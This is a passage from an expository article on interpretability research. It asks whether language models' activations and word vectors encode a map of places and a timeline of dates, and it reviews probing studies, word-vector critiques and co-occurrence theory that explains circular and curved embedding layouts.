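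Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the model has separate codes for different types of item, such as the latitudes of cities and those of lakes, which the probe merely adds together. They left one type at a time out of the probe's training data and scored each prediction by the share of other items whose predictions landed closer to the true point, so chance is 0.5 and lower is better. For world places in the 70B model, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. For historical figures it stayed at 0.149. For songs, films and books it rose from 0.159 to 0.271, though the probe still put the items in roughly the right order. Songs, films and books cluster in different decades, so a probe trained without one type can order its items correctly but still get their dates wrong. Leaving out whole countries hurt the probes for world places more than leaving out types did.

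The 70B model scored about the same when asked for a place's latitude and longitude as when given only the place's name. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest, plausibly, that training rewards a model for having the relevant facts ready because any question might follow a name. Writing names entirely in capitals lowered the scores, probably because it breaks a name into unfamiliar tokens. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them further, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark and shows that irrelevant text can interfere with recall.

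### What the prompt gives away

These scores are evidence of corpus-level structure only to the extent that the prompt doesn't supply the answer itself, and the spelling of a place's name can partly reveal its location. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the R² for world and US places. Without a language model, a predictor given only the letters can learn from the training places that names ending in "-grad" tend to be in eastern Europe.

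The same study estimated how much of the possible improvement over spelling the Llama-2 probes achieved. For example, if spelling alone gives an R² of 0.5 and the probe reaches 0.88, the probe has gained 0.38 out of a possible 0.5, or 76%. The 7B and 70B models' probes achieved between 63% and 77% for world and US places, and at least 75% for songs, films and books. For historical figures, they achieved 46% with the 7B model and 58% with the 70B model. So except for historical figures with the 7B model, most of what spelling leaves unexplained does come from information beyond the names. But part of an R² of 0.9 could still be achieved by guessing from the letters alone.

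The prompts for the entertainment data also contain a clue to the date. Many titles are too generic to identify a work, so Gurnee and Tegmark added the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". Anyone who knows when King was writing can rule out the 1950s without having heard of the book. Like the state in "Iowa's Dallas County", the creator's name helps only a model that has learned the relevant facts from the corpus.

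Headlines contain much more information about their dates. A reader who remembers the pandemic would date "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" to 2020 or soon after without having seen the article. Gurnee and Tegmark wanted most of their headlines to describe events that could be placed in time, so they kept only stories from the first ten pages of the newspaper and from five desks that cover current events and obituaries, and dropped headlines with question marks.

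The phrase "socially distanced" mentions no year, so the prompt alone does not fix the date. But the model can combine clues in the wording with what it has learned about the decade, which it can't do with "Cleopatra". Adding a full stop after the headline was the only prompt change that clearly raised scores, which fits this reading. Probes did better on the full stop than on the headline's last word, which suggests that the activation there summarizes the sentence. Even with such help, the 7B model achieved only 21% of the headroom on headlines, and the 70B model 54%. The bare names of places and people are therefore better evidence for corpus-level structure, although their scores need the correction for spelling.

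### Birth years, populations and elevations

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied a wider range of attributes: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each attribute, they took 1,000 well-known people or places from Wikidata, another public database. They asked Llama-2-13B questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" and recorded the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers.

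Their method, partial least squares, looks for a few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the answers. If $X$ is the table of activations, it predicts

$$\hat{Y} = XWC^\top,$$

where $W$ reduces each activation to $k$ numbers and $C$ turns those into an answer. A small $k$ leaves the probe little freedom to fit noise. An activation in this model has 5,120 numbers, and seven directions were enough to predict birth year with an R² of 0.91. Every other attribute reached at least 0.79 except elevation, at 0.43. Probes with shuffled answers or random vectors failed. In the question about Nina Foch, the word "born" comes after the name, so the activation had no access to it. The model had information about her birth year at hand before the prompt had said which year was wanted.

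These scores are not directly comparable with Gurnee and Tegmark's, because Heinzerling and Inui used the model's own answer as the target instead of the true value. If the model wrongly answered that a town had a million inhabitants, a probe that returned a million would count as correct. The results therefore show that the activations encode the answer the model is about to give, whether or not that answer is accurate. When Heinzerling and Inui altered activations along these directions, the answers changed. The low score for elevation could mean that the activations encode it poorly, or that the model mostly guesses elevations and there is little to encode. Either would be unsurprising, because few texts about a town depend on its elevation.

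*Revealing economic facts* (2025) took the same approach to economic statistics, training linear models on activations to estimate them.

### Embeddings and newer models

Probing studies still use Llama-2, although it appeared in 2023 and is now several generations old. Barenholtz and *How High Is 0.6?* used it in 2026, as did *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, which found directions in the 7B model's activations that respond to particular US states or separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The activations of the leading commercial models are not public, but several companies sell embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that a model returns for a whole text, mostly for use in search.

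Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, showed how much one can get from these vectors without training a probe. For latitude, one picks a few pairs of places, each with one far north and one far south, and adds up the differences between their embeddings. This gives an axis $d$, and the score of any other text is the cosine of the angle between its embedding $c$ and the axis:

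$$d = \sum_{(p,q)} (p - q), \qquad \text{score}(c) = \frac{c\cdot d}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

With two pairs per axis and an embedding model from Google, the scores for well-known places correlated with latitude at 0.80 and with longitude at 0.94. The method put about 81% of pairs of places in the right order from south to north and 90% from west to east. It placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because the statue has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

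The result matters mainly because the method uses only four places per axis as answers, too few to supply much of a map. A ridge regression fitted on tens of thousands of coordinates might get part of its map from them. A second test, on the longitudes of large cities, is less convincing because the texts included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States". Even so, the agreement between the two orderings varied widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, it was 0.85 from Tokyo eastwards to Manhattan but only 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo.

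For dates, Feuerstein and colleagues used whole texts, so the same doubt applies as with headlines. On that scale, embeddings from Voyage AI scored 0.79 at ordering State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, and an older OpenAI model scored 0.59. With news articles from May 2020 to October 2025, the method ordered days well between the days that defined the axis, but not reliably outside that period. Feuerstein and colleagues concluded that the axis follows the changing content of the news and is not a general timeline. In preliminary tests, the order held when they masked years, events and people's names, but topics and vocabulary also change over time.

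Researchers have tested newer chat models mostly through their answers, and usually in the opposite direction, from coordinates to places. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, gave three recent open models coordinates in Los Angeles and London, asked for descriptions of the surroundings, and scored the answers by similarity to descriptions in Airbnb listings. Without further training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B did worse than descriptions drawn at random from other listings, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better. As with New York, the models seem to know little about where things are inside a city. The comparison probably understates their knowledge, though, because the scoring rewards text that sounds like a listing, and a random listing already does.

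*GPSBench* (2026) asked 14 models to name the place at given coordinates. GPT-5.1 got the country right 81% of the time, the province 61% and the city 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 97%, 73% and 23%. Small shifts in the coordinates made little difference, which suggests that the models were not just recalling memorized strings of digits. The steep drop from country to city could mean that models know which country a point is in and little else, but a continuous, imprecise map would also produce it, since an error of 100 km usually leaves a point in the same country and almost never in the same city.

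## Whether the probes find a map or a sorting into countries and centuries

Researchers fit their probes to true coordinates, so a high score doesn't show whether the geometry came from the model or from those coordinates. The activations may contain something like a map, which the probe only has to rotate and rescale. Or they may record only which country each place is in, and the probe may have learned where the countries are from the coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this second possibility about their own results.

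The difference matters because one sentence is enough to state that Arequipa is in Peru, but it usually takes many texts to establish where countries lie relative to one another and where places lie within them. If that arrangement exists only in the probe's weights, high scores are not evidence that the model learned it from its corpus.

### Three countries and no map

Suppose a model has three directions in its activations, all at right angles, for Norway, Kenya and Peru. The activation for a place is 1 along its own country's direction and 0 along the other two. Take two cities from each country, with their latitudes rounded: Oslo (60) and Tromsø (70), Lodwar (3) and Mombasa (−4), Piura (−5) and Lima (−12). The countries' averages are 65, −0.5 and −8.5, and a linear probe can simply use these as its weights:

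$$\hat{y} = 65\,n - 0.5\,k - 8.5\,p,$$

where $n$, $k$ and $p$ are the activation's values along the three directions. The probe puts every city at its country's average latitude. It misses by 5 degrees in Norway and 3.5 degrees elsewhere, and its R² is 0.985. But the activations contain no geography at all. The three directions are equally far apart, and they would be the same if Peru were in the Arctic. Everything about latitude is in the weights, which came from the researcher's coordinates.

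One can test this country-membership hypothesis by leaving a country out of the probe's training data. If the probe trains only on cities in Norway and Kenya, its training data don't determine the weight for Peru, so ridge regression leaves that weight at zero. With a constant term in the formula, the probe would put both Lima and Piura at about 32 degrees north, the average latitude of the four cities it trained on. If the activations contained a map, the probe could use what it had learned from the other countries to place Peru.

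### Leaving out countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six of their data sets, leaving out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. These are the results for the 70B model, on the same scale as in their test with types of places, where 0.5 is chance and lower is better:

| Data set | Group left out | Error with the group in training | Error with the group left out |
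|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probe's error more than doubles for a country left out of its training data but stays far below chance, so the model cannot be storing only a list of unrelated countries. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, the probe generally put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but not in the right place. They took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

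Leaving a century out of the probe's training data made almost no difference. If the model had a separate, unrelated feature for each century, the probe would have had no basis for dating items from the missing one, so the activations must represent the centuries in some kind of order. The test is easier for time than for space, though, because a missing century has a neighbour on each side.

Using a larger model did not help much. The error for unseen countries was 0.170 with the 7B model and 0.164 with one ten times as large.

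The test does not rule out a more complicated version of the hypothesis, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged. A model could have features for groups of places that cross borders, such as South American, Andean or Spanish-speaking places. The probe would learn weights for these features from places in Bolivia and Ecuador, and those weights would put Peruvian places in roughly the right area even if the probe's training data included none of them.

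Their other checks do less to distinguish the two readings. Probes trained without one type of place still did well on that type, but a lake and a city in Peru share a country, so country features would carry over too. They also trained probes on only a few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, which left the probe with a hundredth to a thousandth of its weights. As they added components, the predicted order of the items became accurate much sooner than the predicted values. They argued that space and time must be prominent in the activations to show up in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs the additional weights to convert units. But country membership is also prominent. Barenholtz found that it accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations for places.

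A more direct approach is to give the probe less geographic information. Feuerstein and colleagues gave it only four places per axis, and it still put well-known places in roughly the right order. If the model represented countries as unrelated directions, places outside the countries of those four would all have scored about zero. Karkada and colleagues laid out US states from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, without using any coordinates to fit the layout. They did set aside the strongest component, which reflected whether a state's name has two tokens.

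### Between a list and a map

Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that the model has something between a map and a sorting, which they called a hierarchical mesh. The model would represent each place as a weighted mixture of nearby reference points at several levels of detail, such as continents, countries and regions. They expected larger models to have more reference points and more levels. A model with enough of both would have a map, so on this view the two readings differ only in degree.

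Membership features can also form a geometric layout. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is the case, from value-coding features, which record a quantity such as a coordinate. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. Each month's name was a presence feature, but the network arranged the twelve months in a circle, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. Country features could form a similar layout if texts mention neighbouring countries together. The circle disappeared when the network had enough dimensions to give every month its own direction, so this kind of layout depends on a shortage of dimensions.

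For comparison, Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another, a task that requires coordinates. A probe recovered the positions of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the part of its city vectors that encodes coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that part and kept the rest. Predicting the next word doesn't directly require coordinates, so a language model's activations may well be messier.

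People's geographic knowledge is messy too. In a 1978 experiment by Stevens and Coupe, most participants in San Diego thought Reno was to the northeast, because Nevada is east of California. It is actually to the northwest. Stevens and Coupe concluded that people remember where the states are and infer the positions of cities from them.

In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) asked three models 14 questions about directions, ten times each. When the positions of the states or countries suggested the wrong answer, GPT-4 was right 33% of the time, compared with 86% on the other questions. Llama-2-70B was right 7% of the time, compared with 89%. One question asked for the direction from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto, which is slightly further south even though Canada is north of the United States. The models almost always got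 the "east" in "southeast" right, so some of the errors may only show that small differences in latitude are hard. *GPSBench*, a later test, has 22 questions about directions. On those where the country is misleading, accuracy was 70% when the prompt gave only the place names and 100% when it also gave the coordinates.

These results fit a model that sorts places into countries and has a rough map of the countries. But they can't settle what the activations contain, because a model may fail to use information that a probe can read from its activations. GPT-4 sometimes printed the right coordinates for both cities and still got the direction between them wrong.

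### What word vectors recover

Barenholtz presents the most thorough challenge to the claim that the probes find a map. Places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbours, so texts describe them with similar words. A probe could use these similarities even if the model had built nothing like a map. To find out how far they go, he replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors, averaging the vectors when a name had several words. He kept Gurnee and Tegmark's places, historical figures, training split and type of probe.

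The probes reached an R² of 0.50 for coordinates with GloVe, 0.56 with word2vec and 0.59 with fastText, a similar method that also uses parts of words. For year of death, they reached between 0.42 and 0.57. These scores are well below Llama-2's, but they are high for methods that give two towns with the same name the same vector and represent "Carl Sagan" only through separate vectors for "Carl" and "Sagan".

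To remove this handicap, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own vector. Training fits the vector to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. These vectors are also static, but each belongs to one place or person. They exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the table compares all the methods on those items only. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller and less extensively trained language model than Llama-2-7B.

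| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
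| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For dates, the article vectors do better than Pythia, and their R² is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. For places, they match Pythia, as Barenholtz says, but only in R². Pythia's median error is half as large. Because R² depends on squared errors, a few places put on the wrong continent can lower it substantially even when many other predictions are good. Pythia's predictions must therefore typically be closer, with some very bad misses, while the article vectors' predictions are consistently imprecise.

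Barenholtz also notes two advantages of the article vectors. Each vector is already matched to the right place, whereas a language model has to work out from the letters which place a name refers to. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. He therefore offers them as proof that fixed word associations can reach such scores, not as a fair competitor to Llama-2. The places with an article vector are also easier than those without one, on which Llama-2 gets 0.70 and 0.71.

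Another of his experiments suggests that the two kinds of vectors contain much of the same information. He fitted a linear formula to predict each Llama-2 activation from the static word vectors, then subtracted the prediction. This removed a third or less of the activations' variance, but the R² for coordinates dropped from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same share of the variance made almost no difference.

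### Order inside countries and centuries

Barenholtz then measured how well sorting alone could do. A predictor that is given a place's true country and returns the average position of that country's training places gets an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes. A perfect map could score only about 0.04 more, so R² on this data set barely distinguishes a map from a sorting.

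He therefore measured the order within countries separately, by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true positions and correlating what remained. Sorting places only by country would give a correlation of 0. On a slightly larger set of places, the correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, 0.20 and 0.12 with Pythia, and about 0.05 with GloVe. When he replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the detail within countries was adding more noise than information.

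However, a blurred map would also give weak order within countries. About 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries, while the Llama-2 probe's errors amount to 12% of it. If the errors were random and had nothing to do with borders, the correlation within countries would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.12}} = 0.5,$$

and the same calculation gives about 0.45 for longitude. Llama-2's 0.35 and 0.23 fall between a blurred map and a pure sorting. Even these figures don't require a map, since a model that half confuses a northern Peruvian town with an Ecuadorian one would move it north, which happens to be correct.

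Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. R² fell to 0.01 or less. Even a perfect map would have lost nearly everything, because the removal takes out the average position of every country, so the drop is not decisive evidence for sorting. Some order within countries did survive, and a new probe trained on the remainder got 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. This was much better than the original probe, which had presumably used its weights mainly to tell countries apart. When he also removed what GloVe could predict, these figures fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of the order within countries is not found in averaged word vectors.

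So Llama-2-7B has more than country labels. It might still have labels for states and provinces, which some of the prompts include. In Gurnee and Tegmark's US data, which Barenholtz did not analyse, every place is in the same country, yet the 7B model's probe reached an R² of 0.80. State labels could explain much of that score, but not why the probe still did far better than chance on states left out of its training data.

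Centuries differ from countries because their borders follow from the dates, so putting people in the right century is the same as dating them roughly. A predictor given the true century gets an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places, since a hundred years is a small part of the nearly 2,800 covered. Within centuries, no probe had an R² above 0.14, which is expected when the typical error is close to a century. The probes recover a coarse timeline, and the test with whole centuries left out suggests that its order comes from the activations.

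### Leaving out whole continents

A country left out of training still has its neighbours in the data. Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out whole continents, and every probe failed. With Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average every time. The values were −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the article vectors.

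The test partly demands something linear probes do badly. Nearly every place far west of Greenwich is in the Americas, so a probe trained on the other continents has to extrapolate to longitudes outside its training data. Llama-2's median error there was 152 degrees. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 in the middle of the Pacific, so a model could represent the globe well without having a direction that increases evenly from west to east.

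When the probe trained without European places, its median error for Europe was 34 degrees, compared with 3 degrees when it trained on places from every continent. This error is harder to dismiss, because Canada, Mongolia and Japan provide training places at European latitudes, and latitude has no jumps. When it trained without Asian places, its median error for Asia was 6.5 degrees. The direction the probe learns for latitude seems to hold across some continents but not others. The activations look more like several regional maps, which the probe joins using the researcher's coordinates, than like one map of the world.

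The probes did somewhat better on time. Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods of equal size and left out one period at a time. Overall, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors he tested. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years, about the same as its usual error. It was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. Feuerstein and colleagues found the same pattern with news dates.

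Larger models might do better, and Llama-2-7B is the largest that Barenholtz tested. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested Gurnee and Tegmark's places on a wide range of model families and found that scores rose steadily with size. Wider activations alone do not seem to explain this, because scores fell slightly when the researchers doubled the width by repeating each activation. Higher scores do not necessarily mean a better-connected map, however. With unseen countries, going from 7B to 70B parameters barely reduced the error, and nobody appears to have published the continent test for the 70B model or for anything more recent.

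A model can learn many facts about places without learning to infer what lies between them. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London, then tested them on parts of each city withheld from training. Models that received coordinates as text were best at recalling the descriptions they had trained on, but models that received a continuous numerical encoding of the location did better in the withheld areas.

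### Whether word vectors debunk the map

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their study as a choice between "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" and representations that reflect the real world, and concluded in favour of the second. Barenholtz uses static word vectors to represent the first. Since these vectors achieve much of the same score, he argues, we cannot tell from a successful probe which is true. He does not claim that language models lack a model of the world, and he leaves aside experiments that alter activations or test behaviour. His criticism of what people have inferred from probe scores seems right. Anyone who reports such a score should also report what word vectors get on the same items.

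But we don't have to choose between the two if the corpus statistics themselves contain a layout. Static vectors such as GloVe and word2vec are computed only from how words are used in the corpus, so the spelling of "Lima" has no effect on its vector. If such vectors place towns roughly where they are, that information must have been in the way people use the words. This supports the claim that a corpus contains a layout and undermines the idea that a large network needed sophisticated processing to discover it.

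It is less certain how much of a layout the word vectors contain, because the country-membership hypothesis also applies to them. GloVe orders places within countries hardly better than chance, and the article vectors score only 0.25 for latitude and 0.11 for longitude. Still, the geographic signal in the word vectors does not depend on country names alone. When Barenholtz removed the 20 directions that best capture 68 country names from the GloVe vectors, R² for latitude fell by 0.095 from 0.47, while doing the same for random sets of similar words lowered it by 0.032. The rest of the signal is spread over ordinary vocabulary. For example, the vectors of places further east are more similar to those of words in British spelling, such as "organising" and "centred", and the vectors of places further west are more similar to those of American university names.

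## How word co-occurrence comes to carry the layout of places and dates

Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation for why vectors computed from word co-occurrence contain something like a latitude, with a proof for simple models. Writers mention two months together more often the closer the months are in the year, and something similar holds for years and places. If the rate of co-occurrence depends only on distance, the best vectors for months lie on a circle, those for years on an open curve, and those for places on a curved sheet. A linear probe can recover coordinates from any of these shapes.

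### What word vectors learn

Pick two words at random that appear close together in the corpus. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of picking words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the overall probability of word $i$. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalized co-occurrence matrix has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, and its entries measure how far each pair departs from chance:

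$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

We call this entry the association between the two words. It is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, 0.4 if 1.5 times as often, 1 if three times as often, and −2 if they never appear together. For moderate values it is very close to the logarithm of the ratio $P_{ij}/P_iP_j$, which linguists have long used for the same purpose.

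Word2vec's training pulls together the vectors of words that appear together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its objective with one that is nearly the same while the vectors are still small, and solved the new one exactly. The simplified method behaves much like word2vec in practice. In effect, it looks for the table of vectors $W$, with one row per word, that minimizes

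$$\lVert WW^\top - M^\star\rVert^2,$$

so that the dot product of two words' vectors comes as close as possible to their association. If each vector has $d$ numbers, the best solution uses the $d$ largest eigenvalues $\lambda_\mu$ of $M^\star$ and their eigenvectors $\phi_\mu$. Coordinate $\mu$ of word $i$ is then

$$w_{i\mu} = \sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\;\phi_\mu(i).$$

This is the last step of the method that recovered the four towns, with $M^\star$ in place of the table $G$. But associations between words, unlike the entries of $G$, are not dot products of positions on a flat map, so $M^\star$ usually has many more than two nonzero eigenvalues, and the resulting layout bends through extra dimensions.

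### Four seasons

Suppose each season's name has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons before and after it, and 0.1 with the opposite season. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above it, moved one place to the right. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Its eigenvectors, before scaling to length 1, are:

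| Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.9 gives all four seasons the same coordinate, so only the other three distinguish them. After scaling, the two with eigenvalue 0.9 put spring at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67). These points lie on a circle in the order of the year, although the matrix contains only associations between pairs of seasons. The last eigenvector raises spring and autumn by 0.27 and lowers summer and winter by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

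With all four coordinates, the dot products reproduce the matrix exactly. For spring and summer, for example, the shared coordinate contributes 0.475, the circle contributes 0 and the saddle contributes −0.075, for a total of 0.4.

The eigenvectors are waves. The pair with eigenvalue 0.9 goes up and down once a year, and the last one twice. Waves appear whenever association depends only on distance around a cycle. Number $n$ words from 0 to $n-1$ and let $C(a)$ be the association between words $a$ steps apart. If we multiply the matrix by a wave that completes $k$ cycles, the entry for word $i$ is

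$$\sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+a)}{n} = \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{n}\;\sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{n},$$

because steps forwards and backwards have the same association and their sine terms cancel. The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, and the constant is the eigenvalue. Moving the wave a quarter of a cycle along gives a second eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, and plotting the two against each other gives a circle.

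This symmetry doesn't determine which wave has the largest eigenvalue. If we swap the values 0.4 and 0.1, so that summer goes with winter more than with spring, the matrix is still circulant, but the alternating wave now has eigenvalue 1.2 and the yearly pair only 0.6. The vectors would then mainly separate spring and autumn from summer and winter. Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues if association falls off steadily with distance, because a fast wave has opposite signs at nearby words and the strongest associations largely cancel in its sum.

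Music provides a real case where the layout does not follow the most obvious order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and tests it on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The leading wave arranges the chords around the circle of fifths, so C major is next to F and G major, while C sharp major, one semitone higher, is almost on the opposite side. Vectors are arranged by how things occur together in the corpus, which for chords doesn't match the order of pitch. Likewise, a map of places is accurate only if the way writers mention places together matches their geography.

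### From waves back to coordinates

Years lie on a line with two ends, so their waves must fit that line. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for associations that weaken exponentially as the interval between years grows. The slowest wave rises over most of the line. The next is high in the middle and low at both ends, and plotting the two against each other gives an arch or horseshoe. Faster waves add ripples. For a grid of places, the waves run in two directions and the horseshoe becomes a curved sheet.

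A linear probe reads a coordinate off these shapes by adding waves with suitable weights. On a cycle with positions from −1 to 1, the position is

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac12 \sin 2\pi x + \tfrac13 \sin 3\pi x - \dots\right).$$

The first term gives an R² of 0.61, the first three give 0.83 and the first ten give 0.94. So a few slow waves are enough to estimate position roughly, and each further wave helps less than the one before. Karkada and colleagues proved that when the slow waves come first, the squared error falls at least as fast as $1/r$ on a line and $1/\sqrt r$ on a map, where $r$ is the number of components the probe uses. Halving the squared error on a map can therefore take four times as many components.

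This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes on a few principal components get the order of places and dates right well before the values. It may also help explain why the order within countries was weak in Barenholtz's tests. Fine detail depends on fast waves, which have small eigenvalues and so are most easily lost in noise or left out of short vectors. Word vectors would therefore contain a blurred map even if co-occurrence between places depended only on distance.

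### Months, years and states

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences within 16 words on either side in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. They computed the vectors directly from the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ instead of running word2vec. With these word vectors, they therefore tested whether real text has the assumed regularity, and relied on the 2025 result for the link to actual training.

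The months fit the theory best. Their association falls roughly exponentially with the number of months between them, and their vectors form the predicted circle, except that "May" is out of place because it is also a verb. Storan and colleagues measured the fit in a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, about 17 million words, counting only the uses of "may" that refer to the month. The average associations for each interval accounted for 87% of the variation between pairs of months. They would account for all of the variation if association depended only on the interval. Successive months were typically 31 degrees apart on the circle, where the theory predicts 30, and 66 degrees apart for the wave with two cycles a year, where it predicts 60.

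The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow an open curve close to the predicted one. The curve they follow has kinks at the two world wars, which so many articles discuss that the time between two years no longer determines how often they appear together. The language model Gemma 2 2B has similar shapes in its activations for months and years, but the shape for years is distorted because the model splits a year into separate digits, which makes its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another.

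The 48 contiguous US states are not evenly spaced, so there is no formula for the waves. Karkada and colleagues instead assumed an association that falls exponentially with the distance between the centres of two states, computed its eigenvectors numerically and coloured a map of the country with each. They then did the same with Wikipedia word vectors, with EmbeddingGemma, a small model that produces one vector per text, and with Gemma 2 2B. The leading patterns look alike and vary slowly across the country, for instance from one coast to the other. But the researchers compared them by eye. They also chose by eye the two numbers that define the assumed association, although the patterns hardly depend on those numbers. The evidence is therefore weaker for the states than for months and years, and the states are the case that matters most for maps.

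The states also can't be used to test whether national borders break the symmetry. Suppose four towns lie in a row, the first two in one country and the last two in another, and that association is 1 for a town with itself, 0.6 within a country and 0.1 across the border. The eigenvalues are 1.8, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The eigenvector for 1.4 is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the countries but gives both towns in a country the same value. The pair with eigenvalue 0.4 distinguishes the towns within each country but doesn't show which are nearest the border. So co-occurrence can just as easily sort places by country as map them, depending on how much writers' references to places follow distance and how much they follow borders.

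*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) covers a related case where association falls with distance on a tree of categories. The trees come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Longer vectors include more eigenvectors and so capture finer distinctions. A tree of continents, countries and provinces would presumably give something like the hierarchical mesh that Gurnee and Tegmark guessed at, with large groups of places first and small ones later. Real text about places probably follows both the tree and the distances, but nobody seems to have measured how much it follows each.

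### Deleting the links between months

The circle of months survives when all direct links between months are deleted, because the months keep their associations with other words. Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they changed the matrix of associations, not the text. A sentence about skiing in December and January therefore still counted towards the association of "ski" with each month.

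In the simplest version of the theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words should reproduce the zeros. But with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months again formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors were close to the associations that Karkada and colleagues had deleted.

The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" less often. A matrix with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words restored the order, even though the entries for pairs of months were still zero. Using the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" instead did not restore it, because their use does not vary with the season. As Karkada and colleagues added more seasonal words, the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of words.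 With words picked at random, the error was larger and fell more slowly.

The seasonal words were chosen by how strongly their vectors were related to those of the months. The experiment therefore shows that these words contain enough information to put the months in order, but it does not show that someone could have picked out the words without knowing the months.

### A hidden season behind the words

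Up to this point, the theory simply assumes that association depends on distance. Karkada and colleagues also derive this from a model with a latent variable, the time of year $t$, which the text need not mention. Each word $i$ has a time $t_i$ when it is most common, and its frequency at time $t$ is

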